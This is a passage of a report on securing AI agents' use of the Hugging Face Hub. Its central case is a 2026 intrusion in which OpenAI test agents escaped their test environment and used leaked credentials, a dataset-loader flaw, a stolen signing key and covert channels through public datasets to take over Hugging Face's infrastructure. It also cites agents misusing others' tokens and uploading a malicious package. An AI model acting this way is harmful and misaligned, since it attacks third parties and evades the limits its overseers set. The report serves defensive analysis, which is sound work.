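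None of these credentials records the task. Acme can't issue a token that limits a particular agent to downloading one speech model for one user and adding transcripts to one dataset until the recordings are finished. If that agent assigns part of the work to a second agent, none of the methods Hugging Face describes lets it pass on a narrower version of its own token. Signed requests wouldn't solve these problems, because Meunier and Major exclude both user identity and delegation from their proposal. A request can carry signatures from two agents, but the second signature shows only that the first was present, not that one agent authorised the other.

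A hub could enforce some of the limits in such a token, including the number of downloads, the permitted licences and the maximum file size. It couldn't check whether a download served the task, because it receives only the requests, not the conversation between the user and the agent. The harness has that conversation, but the hub's operator would have to trust what the harness reports.

As a partial workaround until a standard exists, a company can create a fine-grained token for each task, name it after the task and delete it when the agent finishes. The name connects the token to a purpose in the company's own records, and the deletion limits how long a leaked copy would work. This is tedious for a company that runs hundreds of agents a day, and a forgotten token remains valid until somebody cancels it.

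## July 2026: the intrusion through Hugging Face's dataset processing

Tokens limit what outside programs can do on the Hub, but Hugging Face also runs its own programs that open the files users upload. In July 2026, AI agents used one of these programs to break into the company's internal systems. The agents were OpenAI models that had got out of their test environment during an internal test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. They apparently expected to find the test's solutions on Hugging Face.

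### What the Hub does with a new dataset

A dataset's page on the Hub shows the contents in a table, with charts of the values in each column. Visitors can search the rows or run database queries on them. To support this, the Hub converts the first five gigabytes of every dataset to Parquet, according to Hugging Face's *Data Studio*. A server also prepares answers to likely requests in advance and stores them in a database, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset viewer*. Publishing a dataset starts this work, even if no one visits its page. Paying customers get the same service for private datasets.

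The Hub acts as an automated client when it processes datasets. Its workers, the programs that do the processing, open user-uploaded files that nobody has reviewed, much as a build job does. Uploaders can also partly control the processing, because settings in the dataset's description file can specify which files to show and how to group them.

The workers need credentials. The list of settings that Hugging Face published for an older version of the viewer's code includes a token for reading gated datasets, the address of the database, keys to the cloud storage for images and audio, and a private key for signing links to those files. Workers receive these settings as environment variables, so a flaw that lets an uploader read a worker's environment can expose all of them at once.

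That older version ran dataset scripts only for datasets on an approved list, so Hugging Face had already recognised the danger of running an uploader's code on its servers. The July attack instead came through configuration, which looks like harmless data.

### Two flaws in one loader

Both flaws were in the part of the worker that loads data according to a dataset's configuration. To exploit the first, the agents uploaded a dataset whose configuration pointed to files on the worker's disk, and the worker returned their contents as if they were rows of data. According to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, an account by the Italian technology company noze, the worker checked remote addresses against an approved list but didn't check local paths. The agents obtained the worker's secrets and source code this way without running any code of their own.

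The second flaw did let them run code. One configuration field could contain a template in Jinja, the language of chat templates, and the worker evaluated the template without a sandbox.

Hugging Face described the first flaw differently at first. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, only days after the company had cut off the agents. The detailed timeline, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), followed on 27 July, and the company corrected parts of it later. The main differences are:

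| Subject | Disclosure of 16 July | Timeline of 27 July, with corrections |
|---|---|---|
| First flaw | Ran code through a dataset loader | Read local files |
| Models behind the agents | Unknown | OpenAI models |
| Customer data | Still under review | Five datasets, plus records of search queries |
| Duration | A weekend | Two and a half days inside Hugging Face, four and a half in total |

Hugging Face originally wrote that the five datasets held solutions to ExploitGym and CyberGym, a related test. In the corrected text, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces, Hugging Face claims only that the datasets' names and files suggest a connection to the two tests.

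The two companies also seemed to disagree about how the agents got in. The Record, a security news site, pointed out that OpenAI's first account mentioned stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw, while Hugging Face's began with a malicious dataset. A technical report OpenAI published in August largely reconciles the two accounts. On 10 July, an agent found login credentials for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset on the Hub and confirmed that the accounts could upload files. An agent uploaded the malicious dataset the next day. OpenAI doesn't specify which user's account uploaded it, but writes that the agents used leaked user credentials together with flaws in Hugging Face's systems.

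### How far the agents got

Hugging Face recovered records of 17,613 actions by the agents, according to its animated replay of the incident, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*. Most of these actions achieved nothing. The first action took place early on Thursday 9 July and the last on the afternoon of Monday 13 July. The agents spent the first two days outside Hugging Face's systems. On Saturday 11 July, the day they got in, they carried out 7,677 actions, or 44% of the total.

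The agents ran code on 41 workers, by OpenAI's count. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in a single worker to administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of machines that run containers). A stolen credential for a connector that several clusters shared helped them greatly, and noze reports that a setup error had given it full administrator rights. The agents also used a stolen key to enter the company's private network, read an internal database and downloaded four private code repositories.

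*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (2026), an analysis of the two companies' statements, notes that Hugging Face's internal access controls blocked 84 operations against stores of credentials and cluster keys. The agents still read one object that contained 136 keys.

According to extracts in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face's engineers considered the individual weaknesses familiar. They listed unsafe dataset processing, exposed cloud credentials, overly broad access and secrets that stayed valid for too long. They thought a capable person could have exploited the same flaws, but that the agents could try far more paths and return to earlier ones when something failed.

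### What Hugging Face found untouched

Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with any of its millions of public models, datasets and Spaces. It also compared its container images and published software packages with the expected hashes and verified that they were clean. The second finding is stronger because the first rests only on an absence of evidence.

An attacker who changed a model through the normal upload route would create a new commit, which the owner could see. Someone with control of the storage might be able to replace a file without creating a commit. The published accounts don't establish that the agents had such control, but the possibility is a good reason for publishers to sign their models outside the Hub. A user who checked IBM's signature on a Granite model could detect a replacement without relying on Hugging Face's servers.

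The agents gained permission to change some of the company's private code. OpenAI reports that they modified one private repository, proposed a draft change and triggered its automated tests. The proposal was closed without being merged, and no release included it. Hugging Face's finding that no unauthorised change shipped is consistent with this, but it doesn't mean the agents altered no code.

Hugging Face likewise found no sign that the agents had copied the internal database in bulk, or had written to it from the machines the company examined. According to OpenAI's report, the agents did take a 16-megabyte private archive of CyberGym material, which they encrypted and uploaded in five pieces to a public dataset on the Hub.

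### Would the repairs have stopped it?

By 16 July, Hugging Face had fixed the flaws that let the agents run code, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. It had also introduced stricter rules for its clusters and faster alerts.

Closing the flaws was the most urgent repair, because anyone who could upload a dataset might have used them. But the workers still have to open strangers' files in many formats, and the repeated fixes to the client libraries suggest that developers will find more flaws of this kind. OpenAI's report describes a third, which let a crafted file make a worker return a small piece of its memory. Hugging Face's July announcement mentions only flaws that let attackers run code, so it isn't evidence that the company had fixed this one too.

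A more lasting solution would be to assume that an attacker will eventually take over a worker and leave nothing valuable in it. One program could open the upload in an isolated environment with no network access, then pass plain rows to another program that holds the database password. For a gated dataset, a third program could fetch the files first, so the program that opens them would never need a token. This would make the pipeline slower and more complicated. The repairs announced on 16 July don't include such a separation, although Hugging Face later listed narrow trust boundaries and short-lived credentials among its priorities.

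Turning off previews would also remove the risk to Hugging Face but shift some of it to users. People and agents would have to download an unfamiliar dataset to see what it contains. Tessl's *Hugging Face Dataset Viewer*, a published set of instructions, has agents preview the first rows through the Hub's servers. A company with a security team is better placed to open suspicious files than thousands of users with laptops, provided it isolates the work properly.

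There is some direct evidence that replacing the credentials worked. When OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files on 20 July, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. But the agents had also taken a key that Hugging Face's systems used to sign identity tokens, and noze reports that they used it to make valid tokens. Cancelling stolen tokens doesn't stop an intruder who can make new ones, so a company whose signing key is stolen has to replace that key as well.

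New credentials that stay valid for months also have the same weakness as the old ones. Tailscale, which makes the private-network software that Hugging Face used, argues that identity-based logins for programs could have reduced the risk from the stolen network key. Tailscale sells that feature, but its argument is sound. A month before, Hugging Face had used trusted publishers to apply the same principle to its customers' build jobs.

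The stricter cluster rules, called admission controls, determine which containers may start and with what permissions. They could have blocked one of the agents' main steps, starting a container with access to the whole machine's disk. They wouldn't have stopped the first worker from leaking its secrets. An administrator can usually change these rules, so the connector's excessive rights would have weakened this protection. According to noze, Hugging Face also blocked containers from reaching the cloud service that issues credentials to machines. This closes a route the agents used, and it is easier to assess than the new admission rules, which the company didn't describe in its July announcement.

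Hugging Face's improved alerts now call a responder within minutes of a serious warning, on any day of the week. The agents got in on a Saturday and needed several hours to gain control of the clusters, so a quick response could have limited the damage considerably. Several monitoring tools did produce warnings during the attack, but according to noze, nothing combined them or raised their priority. An AI system that sorts security warnings eventually connected the signals and revealed the intrusion. Alerting responders faster does little if the system has marked a warning as minor, so this fix depends on Hugging Face also keeping its promise to improve detection.

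### Hosted models that refused to read the logs

Hugging Face's investigators needed AI to read the agents' logs, because checking more than 17,000 events by hand was impractical. They first tried commercial models that run on their providers' servers. Safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) identified the models as Anthropic's.

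The investigators then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on the company's own machines. They finished the analysis in hours, while Hugging Face estimated that it would normally take days. None of the stolen credentials in the logs left the company.

The delay could have affected the repairs, because a company can't replace a stolen credential it doesn't know about. The agents had disguised much of their data, and a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that the investigators recovered after decoding that data, according to noze.

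Hugging Face added that this was not an argument against safety filters on hosted models. A provider that sees only the text of a request has little evidence of the sender's purpose, and an attacker could easily claim to be investigating an incident. OpenAI addresses this by checking who the user is, and says it gave Hugging Face access to its programme for approved security teams (OpenAI, 2026). Approval helps most if a company gets it before an attack, and the company must still be willing to send its logs to an outside provider.

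Hugging Face recommends that companies prepare a capable model they can run on their own infrastructure. That is good advice for companies with the hardware, but many smaller ones couldn't run such a model at short notice. They would also have to vet it like any other download. Hugging Face used a copy of GLM-5.2 that NVIDIA had quantized.

### An upload that broke no rules

Almost none of the access controls on downloads were relevant to this attack, because the agents got in by uploading a malicious dataset through an account that was allowed to upload datasets, and Hugging Face's own worker fetched it. Gating a model or pinning a revision protects against other problems. A signature on the dataset might have helped investigators trace it, but the worker would still have processed it.

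Rate limits wouldn't have helped either. The agents took 17,613 actions over about 108 hours, an average of 14 every five minutes, or 27 on the busiest day. A free account's limit for API requests alone is 1,000 every five minutes. One action could involve several requests, but many actions didn't touch the Hub at all, so the agents could have done most of this work without coming near a limit.

Stricter rules for new accounts would have had a limited effect because the agents already held credentials for 14 existing accounts. Cancelling those credentials wouldn't have been enough by itself, since anyone can open a free account. If Hugging Face delayed the processing of uploads from new accounts and honest users reported leaked tokens through its revocation endpoint, an attacker would have fewer ways to get a file processed immediately, although one overlooked token would still allow it.

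Earlier, on 26 May, agents in an unrelated OpenAI workload found six leaked Hugging Face tokens belonging to other people and used them to create a repository and a small hosted application on the Hub. In an assessment published in September 2026, Anthropic reported that 15 systems had installed a malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded to PyPI during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic had first disclosed the incident in July.

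Many agents upload to Hugging Face at their users' request, so it could hardly respond by banning agent uploads. It also invites people to publish traces, which are step-by-step records of sessions with coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. These traces include the output of the tools an agent used, so a careless upload could reveal an access token. The agents in July found their 14 credentials in a public dataset, and a growing collection of traces could give later attackers more places to look for them.

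The agents also used public datasets to pass instructions to the workers they had taken over and to collect the results. To an outside observer, this would have looked like ordinary traffic to a well-known website. A company that lets its servers contact the Hub therefore can't assume that everything they send there is harmless. Allowing a server to download from the Hub but not upload to it would stop the server from returning results this way, but it could still receive instructions.

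### Limits of a single case

One incident can't show how often agents will attack a hub. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability, and the model that did most of the work was an internal prototype never intended for release. Agents that people use for ordinary work have different instructions and more safeguards. But an attacker could also remove safeguards, so the unusual test conditions are only partly reassuring.

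The case also doesn't show whether other hubs process uploads more safely. Most of the public evidence comes from OpenAI and Hugging Face, and both have reasons to present their own response favourably. Their accounts match on the main events, and each company published details that embarrassed it. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, agreed to independently examine the models' behaviour, but not the security of Hugging Face's servers.

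This case also cannot show which repair matters most. Hugging Face made several changes within days, after it had cut off the agents, so none of the changes was tested separately against the same attack. A useful test would give an outside team an ordinary account and one compromised worker, and measure how far the team could get with each protection turned on.

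## August to December 2026: a controlled path between agents and the repository

Hugging Face can repair its own servers, but organisations that use the Hub also have to protect themselves from what their agents download. One way is to block direct connections to the Hub and have agents request models from an internal service, which fetches the files and applies the same rules to every request.

The network has to block direct connections to the Hub, because settings are too easy to change. Hugging Face's client library reads the Hub's address from an environment variable, `HF_ENDPOINT`, so a company can send all its programs to the internal service by setting one value. If that service refuses a request, an agent could change the value back or download the file with an ordinary web request, unless a firewall stops the connection.

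### One download in nine steps

Suppose an agent at an insurance company has to sort customers' letters and wants a language model with seven billion parameters. The weights take up 14 gigabytes. The request goes through nine steps:

| Step | Failure it prevents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent proposes a name | Downloads that nobody records | A short wait |
| 2. The service checks the publisher against a list | Lookalike and invented names | Models from unlisted publishers |
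| 3. It resolves the name to a commit hash | Files that change between the checks and the download | One request, and no automatic updates |
| 4. It downloads the files once | Repeated transfers and rate-limit errors | About two minutes at one gigabit per second |
| 5. It checks the hashes and any signature | Damaged or replaced files | Seconds, or most models if it insists on a signature |
| 6. It refuses formats that run code | Attacks during loading | Pickle-only models and those with custom code |
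| 7. It reads the Hub's scan result | Known malware | False alarms, and minutes of delay for new uploads |
| 8. It stores a copy | Outages and deleted models | 14 gigabytes for each revision |
| 9. An isolated loader opens the model | Theft of credentials and data by an attack that got through | Setup work, and failures in models that fetch more files |

The service can do some of the later checks early. The Hub lists a repository's files and scan results before anyone downloads them, so the service could refuse a pickle-only model straight away and save the two minutes. It should still check the formats after the download, because a file's name may not match its contents.

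Searches found no test of the whole sequence, so the case for it depends on the evidence for each step. Resolving the hash and downloading once need little evidence because their benefits follow from how Git and caches work.

### How much choice does a list of publishers remove?

Downloads are so concentrated that a short list of publishers would cover most of them. The 50 most-downloaded publishers account for 80.22% of all downloads from the Hub, according to an analysis by Hugging Face. A company could even approve models individually. In Friedman's sample of the 3,000 most popular models, the top 500 had 79.1% of the downloads. If each model took an hour to review, reviewing 500 would take one person about three months.

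A list of famous companies would leave out much more. According to Reynolds, about half of all downloads are of models made by individuals or by groups without a clear geographic base. It would also need regular updates. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the Hub's download history from 2020 to 2025, found that Google, Meta and OpenAI had lost much of their dominance to unaffiliated developers, community organisations and Chinese companies.

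These figures describe past downloads, many of them by old scripts, so they don't show how often a list would block a sensible choice by an agent. A company could find out by running the list for a month without enforcing it and recording which downloads it would have blocked. The company could also limit agents' search results to listed publishers, which would keep agents from reading instructions that unlisted publishers had hidden in model cards.

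A list of publishers doesn't stop an intruder who uploads through a listed publisher's account. A waiting period before the service accepts new revisions would give the publisher time to notice the upload.

### Signatures, formats and scans

Kliukovkin's tests showed that checking hashes takes almost no extra time if the service calculates them as the data arrives. Signatures are harder to require because so few publishers use them. The service could record which publishers sign their models and refuse unsigned uploads from them. It would still accept unsigned models from everyone else, but an intruder couldn't get a fake IBM model through by leaving out the signature.

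Refusing formats that can run code removes the largest known group of attacks. The service has to reject pickle files, Python files, and any configuration that points to code in another repository. Chat templates need an exception because most chat models include them. The company can supply its own reviewed template or run the publisher's inside the isolated loader.

This means losing popular models that come only as pickle files. For a model it can't replace, the company could use PickleBall, which limits what a pickle file may import and call. Kellas and colleagues found that it added a median of 0.42 milliseconds, or 1.75%, to loading time. Creating the rules for a library took a median of 14 seconds, and developers need to repeat this only when the library's code changes. PickleBall is fast enough to use, but it rejected a fifth of the harmless models in its tests. The company could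 instead convert the model to safetensors on an isolated machine, but the converted file would no longer match the publisher's hash.

Once the service has refused pickle and custom code, the Hub's scan result adds much less protection, because the scanners mostly check those formats. The result is still worth reading, since requesting it takes almost no effort and it may reveal a kind of attack that the format rules missed.

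### Keeping copies

Storage requirements vary widely between models. Hugging Face's *Four weeks of open weights* (2026) lists fifteen notable releases from 16 June to 14 July, ranging from 0.56 billion to 952 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the smallest needs 1.1 gigabytes and the largest 1.9 terabytes. Five complete revisions of the largest would need 9.5 terabytes, although a store that saves unchanged chunks only once, as the Hub does, could need much less.

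The service's stored copy of a malicious model remains after the Hub removes the original, so the service has to keep checking scan results and removals for everything it holds. It also has to record which programs have loaded each revision. Gated models need separate access rules, or the service would provide them to colleagues who never accepted the terms.

### A loader with nothing to steal

A model could pass all these checks and still contain an attack that nobody recognised, so the loader, the program that opens the files and runs the model, should have as little access as possible. The insurance company could start it in a container that can read only this model, use a graphics processor and exchange text with the agent. The container would have no access tokens and no internet access.

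Hidden code could still run there, but it would find no credentials and couldn't contact its author directly. It could also put harmful instructions in the model's answers, so the agent has to treat those answers as untrusted text. Some libraries download a tokenizer or a second model while loading and fail without a connection, so the service has to fetch those files in advance and check them the same way. The container also shares the machine's graphics drivers, and a flaw in them could let an attacker escape the container.

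A company can monitor the loader as well as isolate it, and researchers have tested such monitoring on a large scale. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) presents RE-MOAT, which records a model's requests to the operating system, as the scanner ModelShield does. Models built with the same framework perform much the same actions when they load, such as reading the model file and reserving memory. RE-MOAT lists the expected actions for each framework and phase of use, and reports any others, such as a network connection.

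To make the lists, the researchers ran 600 harmless models of their own and about 1,000 from the Hub, and checked each new kind of action by hand. They then tested RE-MOAT on 77,974 models from the Hub, 31 demonstration attacks and 334 models from the PickleBall tests. It missed no attacks and raised no false alarms. If the Hub models were typical, the true false-alarm rate is probably below one in 26,000. By the earlier estimate for a scanner that catches 95% of malicious models, a rate about ten times higher would still be low enough for at least half of the alarms on the Hub to be real.

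On a laptop, preparation took between 0.1 and 2.3 seconds, and recording added up to about 3.2 seconds on average. The loading delay grows with file size, so a 14-gigabyte model would take longer than the small ones.

The perfect score covers only attacks on the computer, not backdoors that change a model's answers. Like ModelShield, RE-MOAT could miss an attack set to start on a certain date. RE-MOAT reports forbidden actions but doesn't block them, so it complements isolation but can't replace it.

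Companies can restrict the agent itself in a similar way. On 28 September 2026, NVIDIA launched its Open Agent Safety Platform. Its OpenShell component is free software that blocks an agent's access to files, networks, tools and credentials unless a rule allows it. 杨's *英伟达联手Anthropic发布AI Agent安全工具，称可阻止Hugging Face式攻击*, a Chinese news report, describes another component, Sentry, which runs on a separate chip and isolates agents that try to break the rules. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia debuts system designed to stop AI agents from going awry* (2026), Sentry can isolate an agent within milliseconds.

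NVIDIA said the platform might have prevented the July intrusion, based on what it knew of the incident. This is the seller's estimate, not a test result. OpenShell also restricts only the agents that run inside it, so a company can use it to control its own agents but not an attacker's.

### What governments advise

Australia's cyber security agency published a guide to the risks of outside models and data in October 2025 and revised it in March 2026. Agencies from Britain, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea and the United States co-signed it. The New Zealand edition, NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, recommends many of the same steps, advising organisations to choose reputable suppliers, prefer formats that can't run code, check hashes and signatures, and keep a registry of the model versions they have tested and approved. The agencies also advise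 organisations to "treat all content sourced from the web as untrusted."

The official summary of the revision, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), lists quarantine among the additions. The advice is to put outside data on isolated machines, scan it there, and move it to internal systems only after it passes. The intrusion through Hugging Face's dataset processing four months later showed why this is sensible.

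The agencies also recommend two measures outside the nine steps. Regular performance tests could catch a model that loads safely but gives bad answers, provided nobody has tampered with the test data. Pruning a model (removing some of its weights) or fine-tuning it can disrupt malware hidden in the weights, but often lowers its quality somewhat. After either change, the model no longer matches the publisher's hash and signature, so the organisation would have to sign the new version itself.

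The guide is a checklist and gives no figures on how many attacks each measure stops. The agencies write that safer formats and loading options rarely have significant downsides, but PyTorch's weights-only mode rejected 38% of the harmless models in the PickleBall tests. They are more cautious about scanners and other security tools, whose effectiveness they say is hard to verify.

The guide refers readers to more specialised advice on agents. It also links the risks it describes to an attack classification published by NIST, the US standards agency. That classification helps a company list what could go wrong, but the company still has to decide which checks to make, in what order, and when to refuse a model.

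### The internal service as a target

Every program behind the internal service trusts it, so an attacker who took it over could send altered models to all of them. The service connects to both the internet and the company's network, and it may hold tokens for gated models. Few people outside the company would see a bad file on its private mirror, whereas thousands of outsiders examine what the Hub distributes.

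In 2026, makers of this kind of software learned of flaws in it and fixed them. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) describes one such fix and notes that updating takes more effort for customers who run their own copies than for customers of its hosted service. JFrog sells both. The point is fair, because a fix protects a self-hosted mirror only after somebody installs it.

The company can limit the damage by dividing the work between machines. One machine downloads files into a quarantine area and can't write anywhere else. Another, without internet access, checks them and signs a list of approved names and hashes. Each loader verifies the signature and recalculates the hashes before it opens a model. An attacker who controls the downloading machine or the store could then withhold a model but couldn't replace it with an unapproved one.

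Agents should have read-only access to the store, because otherwise one compromised agent could leave files for the others. Maintaining the extra machines and the signing key may be too much for a small company, which might do better with a hosted service, a short list of approved models and an isolated loader.

### When the Hub is unavailable

A server that downloads its model from the Hub can't start during an outage unless it has a stored copy. A publisher can also delete a model or exclude users in some countries, and governments can block the site. Users in mainland China, for example, have generally been unable to reach the Hub directly since 2023 and use mirrors or local hubs such as ModelScope.

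A company that switches to another hub may lose some of its checks. The 2025 study by Digregorio and colleagues found no public documentation of malware or pickle scanning on Kaggle, which relied mainly on isolated notebooks and standard file formats. The internal service would have no scan results from Kaggle and would need its own scanner. Siddiq and colleagues' comparison of five hubs separates protections that a hub enforces from those that depend on users' awareness. That distinction is useful when choosing a substitute hub, because agents may never see a warning or may ignore it.

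The company also has to check that a mirror's copy matches the original. If the service recorded a hash of each file's contents when it first approved the model, it can compare those hashes with hashes of the mirror's files. A match shows that the bytes are identical, whoever runs the mirror. Commit hashes often don't work for this check, because uploading the same files to another hub creates a new history with new commit hashes.

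Without that record, the company needs the publisher's signature or a list of hashes from another source it trusts. Hashes displayed on the mirror would not prove that its copy matches the original. It is therefore best to save the hashes and signatures before the original disappears.

### NVIDIA's agreement to buy Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026, NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, agreed to buy Hugging Face, the Hub's owner, for $12.93 billion. About $11.9 billion would go to shareholders and up to $1 billion to an employee retention programme, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). As of 4 December, the companies still expected to complete the sale in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve it.

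Until then, Hugging Face had protected its independence. In 2025 it reportedly turned down a $500 million investment that would have made NVIDIA its largest minority shareholder (Nusca, 2026, *It's official*).

In its announcement, NVIDIA promises that the Hub will remain open to models from every developer and that nobody will need its chips to build on the Hub or deploy models through it. NVIDIA is the largest contributor of open models and data to the Hub, with more than 500 models, so it would run the service on which its own models compete with other developers' models.

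Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, writes that US Justice Department officials are asking whether the purchase would let NVIDIA "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use the Hub to hurt rivals. Reuters based its report on two people familiar with the matter, and the department declined to comment. An owner could favour its own models without closing the Hub to anyone, for example by reordering search results. People might notice the change, but an agent that picks from the top few results would probably just follow the new order.

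Download records are a more immediate concern. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* quotes Naveen Chhabra, an analyst at the research company Forrester, who expects NVIDIA to learn weeks before the technology press which models are trending and which datasets customers download. Anyone can already see total downloads, but the Hub's operator can also see which account or IP address requested each file. Some of NVIDIA's biggest customers, including Google and Amazon, are developing competing chips, and their downloads could reveal what they are building. NVIDIA doesn't mention these records in its promises of openness.

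The internal service would hide part of this information. The Hub would see one download of each revision, but not how many of the company's servers use it or how often they restart. It would still see that the company wanted the model, and when. A company could disguise its interest by downloading many models it doesn't need, but this would be expensive because each is 14 gigabytes or more.
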